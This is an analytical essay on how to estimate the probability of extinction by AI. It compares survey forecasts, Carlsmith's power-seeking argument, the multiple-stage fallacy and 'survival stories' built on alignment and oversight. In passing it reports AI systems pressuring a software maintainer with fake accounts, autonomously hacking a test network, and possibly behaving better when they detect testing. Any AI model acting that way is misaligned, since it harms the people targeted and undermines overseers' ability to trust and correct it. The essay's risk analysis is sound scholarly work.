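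Experts now expect faster progress, but even one of their recent forecasts soon looked slow. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 thought AI would have a 50 percent chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. Two years later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the same panel's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

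The tournament doesn't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, and the typical individual did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the long-term risks.

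It is safer to infer only that forecasters should now raise low figures that rested on a belief in slow AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* suggests by how much. In May and June 2026, its median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow, and at 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters thought extinction between a quarter and a sixth as likely as a catastrophe of that size. Applying those ratios to the new figures puts the chance of extinction between about 0.4 and 2.5 percent. The calculation is crude because the two panels differ, but it places one percent near the middle of the range rather than safely below it. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were a little more pessimistic.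 Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the users' average forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

### The case against using these numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such figures. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they identify three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that none works for extinction by AI.

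Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have crashed. Such a set of similar cases is called a reference class. Extinction by AI has none, because we can learn almost nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, but astronomers can use physics and thousands of small impacts to make a reasonable calculation of how often one should happen. The risk from AI depends on invention and politics, which follow no comparable laws.

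That leaves personal judgement, which a listener might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one reliably scored higher under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way of grading forecasts. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

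That claim is too strong. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough. Simply counting how many of the predicted events happen takes even fewer questions. If somebody gives 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, that person is probably exaggerating, because if the true probabilities were 1 percent, this would happen only about one time in twenty. This check isn't possible for AI because nobody has 300 comparable dangers to count, and a good record on elections or benchmark scores may not carry over.

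Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the published figures to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more drawn to forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has reason to report a number near the top of that range.

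The argument about selection is a good one. The argument about scoring is weaker, since a forecaster who follows the rule will report the *mean* of the range, as they acknowledge in a note, and an expected-value calculation requires the mean. If somebody thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 2 percent, the right figure to use is about 1 percent, even though it matches neither possibility. This is perhaps the most respectable way to arrive at a one percent estimate, but it still depends on giving the 2 percent view an even chance of being right.

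A reader of the essay raised a different difficulty, which affects high and low estimates alike. The probability that an asteroid will strike if nobody tries to deflect it has a clear meaning. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so it's unclear what "doing nothing" about AI would mean. A survey answer already takes into account whatever precautions the respondent expects, so it isn't an estimate of the risk without them. If someone gives a low p(doom) because they expect governments to act, their estimate is not a reason for governments to do nothing.

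### Having to choose anyway

Price replied to such doubts that doing nothing is also a choice. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents' forecasts are unreliable but write that "educated guesses are what we must all rely on".

This reply doesn't support 1 percent in particular, because we would need to choose just as urgently if the right figure were 20 percent or one in a million. For the same reason, "we can't rule it out" isn't an argument for 1 percent over 0.01 percent.

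Often a decision depends only on whether the risk is above some threshold, so it doesn't require an exact figure. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* estimates that if the extinction risk from AI is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters forecast, cutting it by a hundredth, to about 0.376 percent, would be worth $10.5 billion to the American government. It values a life at $7 million, applies a time discount of 3 percent a year and assumes that all the deaths would occur in 2100. If the risk is 3 percent, as the experts forecast, the same proportional cut would be worth about $83 billion. A programme that achieved this cut for $1 billion would be worth funding on either group's forecast. At $50 billion, it would still be worth funding on the experts' forecast, but on the superforecasters' it would cost nearly five times its value. A government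 could therefore fund the cheaper programme without settling which group is right, though it would still need evidence that the programme would cut the risk by a hundredth.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a compatible conclusion by a different argument. They want policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. One commenter replied that, because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also be good ones if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position in the essay by arguing that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't reject. This is a fair principle about government, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. It is a strong reason not to ban a model's release based on a guess, but hardly a reason not to fund research.

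### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sceptics sometimes put the chance far below one percent because they have an argument that extinction by AI is practically impossible. *Probing the Improbable*, a 2008 paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, explains why such a low figure may be unreliable. Its test case is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth.

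Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has really given the chance of catastrophe *if its own argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a 1 percent chance if the argument were flawed. The first product is almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

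A flaw rate of one in a thousand is modest. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Calculations fail surprisingly often even when lives depend on them. Hospital staff, for example, get a dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

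The formula limits how far a sceptic can discount a risk. Whatever the argument concludes, the total can't be lower than the chance that it is flawed multiplied by the risk in that case:

| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 10% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.00001% |

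Arguments about AI belong nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Someone who says that AI will always be a mere tool has no tested theory comparable to Newton's mechanics, and can hardly claim to be 99.9 percent sure. Even so, only one of the nine combinations yields one percent, and that combination requires a one in ten chance that the sceptic's argument is flawed and a one in ten chance of extinction if it is.

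The second of those numbers is the weak point. If the argument for safety fails, we still have to estimate how dangerous AI is, which was the original dispute. A bridge can stand even if its safety calculation is faulty. In their own example, Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for this number instead of the 1 percent used above, and their total is about one in a million. Both guesses are defensible, but choosing one over the other changes the total tenfold.

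The formula can also lower estimates. If an argument puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent, but has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk is 2 percent if it is, the total falls to 46 percent. Ord and colleagues accept this, and point out that their correction raises the probability in their examples only because those start from extremely small numbers. A sceptic can also lower the total with another, independent argument for safety. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million, provided that the same mistake doesn't ruin both.

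### One percent as the lowest number on the scale

People may also say one percent because it's the smallest number they would normally think of. The tournament's organisers found evidence of this when they polled college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2 percent for extinction by AI before 2100. The organisers then showed them examples of long odds, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

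Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may protect them from an effect of that size. They also note that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk tended to give higher figures. But nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers. The second answer is also no more trustworthy than the first, because a list full of tiny odds can lower people's answers just as a scale of whole percentages can raise them.

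From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticizes people who treat 1 percent, or even 5 percent, as the minimum probability of a disaster far larger than any on record. It argues that the probabilities of large events often lie very close to zero or one. For example, the chance of tossing 20 heads in a row is below one in a million, and the chance of tossing 40 is below one in a trillion. The essay also argues that earlier technological revolutions all slowed down long before reaching anything like superintelligence.

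The coins illustrate both the point and the reply to it. A fair coin has about a one in a trillion chance of landing heads 40 times in a row, but if there is one chance in a thousand that the coin has two heads, the chance of 40 heads is about one in a thousand. This is the model-error formula again, and From the New World reports that defenders of the floor make a version of this argument. From the New World answers that an established pattern should stand until there is evidence against it, and that the same reply would give weight to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the stakes are infinite. This answer has some force, because two-headed coins are known to exist, whereas a vague "something might be wrong with the model" is no reason to put the chance at one in a thousand rather than one in a million. But the historical pattern is weaker support than the coins, because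 forecasters who expected AI to slow down have often been wrong since 2022.

Forecasters do give estimates below one percent when they have grounds to. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.0043 percent from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and at 0.074 percent from nuclear war. Their estimate for AI was five times the one for nuclear war, but still only 0.38 percent. It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who uses one percent for AI why their estimate is more than twice as high.

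One of the essay's readers, who described holding a "low percent" view, reached it by adding up small probabilities for several particular stories rather than from a general reluctance to say zero. The stories included an AI agent trained towards the wrong goal and a destructive system that somebody builds on purpose. The reader then wondered whether each small probability had good arguments behind it or came only from the same reluctance. If five stories each get 0.2 percent because no smaller number comes to mind, they add up to one percent even though nobody has found a reason for that figure.

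## Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

One way to test whether a small probability has reasons behind it is to split the catastrophe into the steps that lead to it, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The catastrophe he considered is one in which AI systems with goals of their own take power from humanity and keep it. A dozen reviewers and a group of superforecasters gave their own probabilities for his steps, and he published the superforecasters' answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

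The argument is about AI systems that combine three abilities. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand, reasonably accurately, what they could do if they gained power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The premises cover the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

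| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
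| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5.1% | 0.2% |

An argument like this is conjunctive, meaning that all its conditions have to hold. Carlsmith has doubts about several of the middle ones. He expects it to be very hard to make an AI system that would never seek power against its makers' wishes, because developers select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But he thinks it may be much easier to make one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he expects testing to expose many of the failures. He also points out that a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the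 defeat of the whole species.

He treats the numbers as rough. His lowest and highest plausible figures gave results from about 0.1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system built out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

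Small doubts about each of six steps compound quickly. A reader who thinks that each of Carlsmith's numbers is a fifth too high ends up with 1.3 percent instead of 5.1 percent. This nearly fourfold discount is enough to defeat an argument that can survive only a threefold one.

### Three answers from the same forecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the superforecasters' exercise. The participants first worked alone and then questioned one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their views. The table shows the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

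The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and far less worried about the second. Their first three figures multiply to 42 percent, twice his 21 percent, and their last three to 0.5 percent, about a fiftieth of his 25 percent. They thought there was roughly a 10 percent chance that AI systems seeking power would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but only a 5 percent chance that such a disaster would grow until humanity lost control for good.

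The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2 percent, but the same group gave 1 percent when asked for the overall probability. They answered 6 percent to a separate question about an existential catastrophe from AI that had escaped human control. Someone citing the superforecasters can therefore choose among three numbers, the largest thirty times the smallest.

Part of the gap between 0.2 and 1 percent may arise because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose a disaster requires two conditions, and three people estimate the chance of each. Ann gives 90 percent and 10 percent, Ben gives 10 and 90, and Cara gives 10 and 10. The median for each condition is 10 percent, and multiplying the medians gives 1 percent. But Ann's and Ben's own estimates each multiply to 9 percent and Cara's to 1 percent, so the median of the three products is 9 percent. The results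 differ without anyone having made a mistake, because Ann and Ben doubt different conditions and taking the median at each step combines their doubts.

The framing of the question may explain the rest. Some people give a higher probability when they picture the whole catastrophe than when they multiply the probabilities of its steps. The organisers knew this, and asked participants whether their multiplied figure differed from the one they would have given directly.

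The 6 percent estimate covers the period up to 2200, which is 130 years longer. It also assumes that by 2070 somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The superforecasters gave that only a 40 percent chance, so the 6 percent contributes 2.4 percentage points to the overall risk. The extra 130 years could easily account for the difference between 2.4 percent and 1 percent. It is harder to explain why the group gave AGI a 40 percent chance by 2070 and APS systems 80 percent. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, but is unsure whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

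Of the three figures, the 1 percent best summarizes what the group believed about Carlsmith's scenario. The 0.2 percent is a product of medians and may match no participant's opinion, and the 6 percent is conditional on something the group thought would probably not happen.

Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view after seeing the results, but he didn't move far towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and their record on distant events is short. He also considers the last premise largely a matter of ethics, on which skill at forecasting gives no special authority. That is reasonable, but replacing their 40 percent for that premise with his 95 raises their product only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Most of the disagreement is about whether people could recover from a disaster that AI had already caused.

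### When the early steps come true

Carlsmith thought there was about an even chance (0.65 × 0.8, or 52 percent) that by 2070 APS systems would be feasible and people would have strong incentives to build them. By late 2026 both premises looked close to true.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on new and harder tasks. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its best-protected simulated company network without human help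 in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, but the models still planned and carried out an attack at an expert level in one of the fields on Carlsmith's list.

Strategic awareness is harder to establish. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model evidently had some grasp of how to influence people. It is less clear whether it understood what power over people in general would be useful for. The incentives are easier to establish, since companies earn billions of dollars from selling AI agents and compete to make them more capable.

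Setting both premises to 100 percent raises Carlsmith's product to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 9.9 percent. The superforecasters' product rises only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.29 percent, because they already expected these premises to come true.

But the later figures also need reconsidering, because of when and how the earlier premises came true. Carlsmith gave those figures on the assumption that the earlier premises were true, so learning that they are true is not in itself a reason to change them. His 40 percent for the difficulty of safe design covered every date up to 2070, including futures with decades of further research, and he remarked that fifty years is a long time to make progress. The systems arrived within about five years, which gave researchers less time to prepare and left more years before 2070 in which something could go wrong. Developers also built them by machine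 learning, the approach he thought made their goals hard to control. If those facts raise the 40 percent to 60, the total becomes 14.8 percent.

Other evidence suggests a lower risk. People may fix problems as they appear, and when the institute repeated its test, newer Anthropic models attacked less often. That would be a reason to lower the 65 percent for a trillion dollars of damage. Lowering it to 40 percent and keeping the other figures gives a total of 6.1 percent. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that training that penalises a system for lying may similarly teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.

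### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some of Carlsmith's critics object to the method itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this objection in 2016, when he wrote about a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, so at most a 2 percent chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's reasoning, Trump's chance of passing the last two should have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

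Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people fail to update the probability of each later step on the assumption that the earlier ones happened, and that they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also tend to assign middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely.

Failing to update can have a very large effect. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. The chance of passing any one stage, taken alone, is then 50 percent, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 percent. The true chance of passing all six is about 27 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the candidate is strong. After four successes the candidate is almost certainly strong, and has about an 81 percent chance of passing the other two. Arbital's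 *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example of an overlooked route, pointing out that Trump never had to pass the sixth stage, a contested party convention, because he had already won enough delegates.

Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in this way, which goes too far. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he wanted more evidence about the method before people called it a fallacy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the top forecasters in an earlier project had used the method all the time. Another said the name blurs the difference between splitting an event into stages and doing so badly.

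Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the charge to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Anybody who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, he argues, will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. For six steps that is about 1.5 percent, for three it is 12.5 percent, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Soares worked from a shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix, which has only three premises:

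| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones take power from humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| All three, by multiplication | 4.6% | 77% |

When Soares went back to the six-premise version and quickly filled in his own numbers, they came to only 69 percent. He took the difference as a sign that he too was underestimating the later steps.

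If Carlsmith had arrived at 5 percent through a habit of choosing middling numbers, halving the number of steps should have raised his estimate. It didn't, because the average probability he gave each step fell from about 61 percent to about 36 percent. This is weak evidence in his defence, since he wrote the short version after he had grown used to the long one and was trying to keep the two consistent. The spread among his reviewers is stronger evidence, because it shows that six steps evidently allow almost any conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the catastrophe a 65 percent chance, and the philosopher David Thorstad gave it 0.00002 percent. Kokotajlo's figures also give the critics some support, because his probabilities for the six steps multiply to only 44 percent, not 65.

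Carlsmith anticipated this objection in the report, answering that an argument with few or no premises can make it hard to see how many things have to go wrong. He expanded on this in his replies to Soares. Someone might predict that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. That prediction consists of several unlikely events, which a forecaster should separate. Other predictions only look that way, because one underlying cause would bring about all the parts. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, that skill should be a premise of its own. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to whether an estimate is too low. It is better to ask whether each step is necessary and whether the forecaster has taken the earlier ones into account.

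Carlsmith's argument is somewhat vulnerable on both questions. Soares thinks that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everybody, so a world that reaches the first disaster will probably reach the second. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising his 40 percent for the step between them. Raising it to 80 percent would double the total to about 10 percent. On missing routes, he doubted that catastrophes outside his premises made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they made up exactly half, the total would double again, to about 20 percent.

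Even after both corrections, the estimate is barely a quarter of Soares's 77 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from a disagreement about AI, which no rule about multiplying probabilities can settle. Soares is nearly certain that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones, and that governments would waste any warning, as he thinks they wasted the warning of Covid-19. Carlsmith expects that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, the result would be research bans and intense cooperation between countries.

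Soares also applied the method to survival. Suppose humanity can survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently. Somebody trying to sound uncertain might give these conditions 50, 75 and 60 percent, and conclude the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Soares offered these figures as an illustration, not as his own view. The method gives a low probability to whichever outcome is said to require every condition. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. If they had a 30 percent chance whenever at least one condition failed, the overall chance of survival would be about 46 percent.

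The opposite error is just as easy to make. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many separate routes to an outcome can inflate its probability, as when someone assigns 0.2 percent to each of five routes because they can't think of a smaller number. A critic who adds overlooked routes to someone else's estimate therefore needs a reason for the probability assigned to each.

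### Ten steps to transformative AI

The longest chain of steps in this debate leads to the arrival of powerful AI, not to a catastrophe. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this *transformative* AGI, to distinguish it from systems that are brilliant but expensive or uneven. They list ten requirements for it, which fall into three groups.

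| Requirements | Probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms; a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 60%, 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour; cheap and capable robots; enough chips and electricity | 16%, 60%, 46% | 4.4% |
| No derailment by regulation, by the AI's own warnings, or by war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 38% |
| All ten | | 0.4% |

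They acknowledge that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". To reach even 10 percent, the ten figures would have to average about 79 percent, and theirs average about 58. They say they avoid two of the errors Yudkowsky describes, because their steps are general enough to cover the plausible routes and their probabilities are properly conditional. For instance, they think war and regulation become more likely if AGI is in sight, and they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world does.

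A commenter on the forum page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected mainly that the paper requires success in every area, when success in one can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, reduce the need for cheap chips. The commenter compared this to adding five random quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. Their sum has a 50 percent chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32.

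The paper's reply, that it multiplies conditional probabilities rather than unconditional ones, does not address the commenter's objection. The mistake in the commenter's example is to require all five quantities. Because they are independent, conditioning each on the others leaves the answer at 1 in 32.

The complaint applies to only part of the paper. In the step with the lowest probability, the 16 percent for running costs, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine a range of estimates for how much computing AGI needs with another for how efficient hardware becomes. A gain in one can then make up for a shortfall in the other, and the commenter withdrew some of the criticism for this reason. The complaint does apply to a later step, making enough chips, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put at 46 percent. They say this would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and almost impossible if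 it needed a billion. But if AGI costs less than $25 an hour, it probably needs little computing, and the chips should be easier to supply. The 46 percent may well be too low.

Events have also given reason to doubt the cost estimate. The network break-ins that the UK institute reported in December 2026 cost less than $25 per hour of human work replaced if an expert would need more than seven hours for the same job, which seems very likely. But hacking is only one skill, and the paper's threshold applies to nearly all work, including physical work by robots.

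The low figure also depends heavily on the deadline. The paper's estimate for 2043 is 0.4 percent, but Sanders has said that its estimate for 2100 is 41 percent, and he guessed about 3 percent for 2053. Treating the 0.4 percent as a general reason to dismiss powerful AI is therefore a misreading.

It isn't an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe by 2043 either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish disasters in which AI does ordinary work on a vast scale from those in which it does one exceptional thing, such as designing a deadly virus. A system that had to do this only once wouldn't need to be cheap, or good at most jobs, so we can learn almost nothing about that danger from the ten steps.

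### A 2.6 percent estimate and its critic

A more recent chain comes from a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everybody. He found their near-certainty unjustified and listed five things that might prevent the disaster:

| What might prevent it, if everything above has not | Chance that it does |
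|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% |
| Better safety methods make them safe | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

Disaster requires all five safeguards to fail, so Bentham's Bulldog put its probability at 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. He separately gave about an 8 percent chance to people using AI to cause a comparable disaster. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that each figure assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

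Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered in 2026 that good intentions are not enough, and accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. His most telling example concerns the two safety stages. The second stage, better safety methods, matters only if ordinary training has already failed. Yet the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gives for optimism at that stage include steering AI systems by reinforcement learning, which is a form of training, and training them in many different environments. Harms calls this double counting and asks why the two stages are separate at all.

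Two stages with a 70 percent chance of success each give a 91 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the arguments for the two stages overlap so much that they support only one 70 percent chance, the risk rises from 2.6 to 8.6 percent. If the better methods do add something, but have a 40 percent chance of working once ordinary training has failed, the risk is 5.2 percent.

Harms later conceded that he might have misread the stage about ordinary training. He had taken it to mean only training on human ratings of an AI's answers, but a reader told him that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant present-day safety methods in general. The broader reading makes the stage more plausible, but it also makes the double counting worse, because if present-day methods have already failed, fewer methods remain for the next stage.

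Harms also lists dangers that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, a single rogue system might threaten everybody even if most systems were safe, or humans might gradually lose influence as AI systems outcompeted them. Bentham's Bulldog had already counted deliberate misuse in his separate 8 percent. The other dangers could well raise his total, but Harms gives no probabilities for them.

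Harms is less convincing about taking an "outside view", which means estimating a step from general experience instead of its details. He imagines somebody who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 percent sounds modest for a year that nobody knows much about. Over the century, that implies a 63 percent chance of extinction. The example shows how a careless figure can badly distort the result when it is repeated a hundred times. Bentham's Bulldog uses only five stages, with different figures for each, and whether those figures are careless depends on the reasons behind them.

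Two of the five stages also depend on what people choose to do. The 10 percent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents includes the possibility of a worldwide ban, and the 60 percent chance of a near miss assumes that people would react by shutting the systems down. Harms objects to being less worried because humanity might stop. That hope belongs in a forecast but, like the precautions that survey answers take for granted, not in a decision about whether to prepare for a shutdown. Without the near-miss stage, the chain gives a baseline risk of 6.5 percent. Including it lowers the risk by 3.9 percentage points, to 2.6 percent.

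## Counting the ways to survive

Carlsmith had listed the steps that lead to a disaster, and Bentham's Bulldog listed things that might prevent one. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, turns the second approach into a general method. It starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to think that one of these premises is false. The paper calls each way a premise could be false a survival story, and it describes four.

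In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, the world bans the research needed to make AI that powerful. If AI does become that powerful, people may still survive through alignment, which here means that the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. The last possibility is oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity.

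One story is enough to save everybody, so doom requires all four to fail. If s₁ is the chance that the first story comes true, s₂ the chance that the second does given that the first has failed, and so on, then

P(doom) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

Doom here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. It doesn't include a future in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for five imaginary people:

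| Chance that the story comes true, if those above it fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

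The pessimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does. Over four stories, this makes the pessimist's probability of doom 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper mistakenly applies that number to survival.) Their probabilities of survival differ less than threefold, at 34 percent for the pessimist and 99.99 percent for the optimist.

Which ratio matters depends on the decision. The value of a measure that removes a tenth of the danger is proportional to the chance of doom, so one of the two would value it thousands of times more than the other. They would value a pension nearly the same, because the value of anything that only survivors can enjoy is proportional to the chance of survival.

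### How much hope is enough

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", even for fairly hopeful people. If someone gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance, that leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of doom to 5 percent or less, alignment and oversight together must then have at least a 75 percent chance of saving us. They call this a strong attitude to have to adopt.

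It isn't very strong, because two stories with an even chance each already give 75 percent between them. The risk falls quickly as a person becomes a little more hopeful about every story:

| Chance that each of the four stories succeeds | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 60% | 2.6% |
| 70% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

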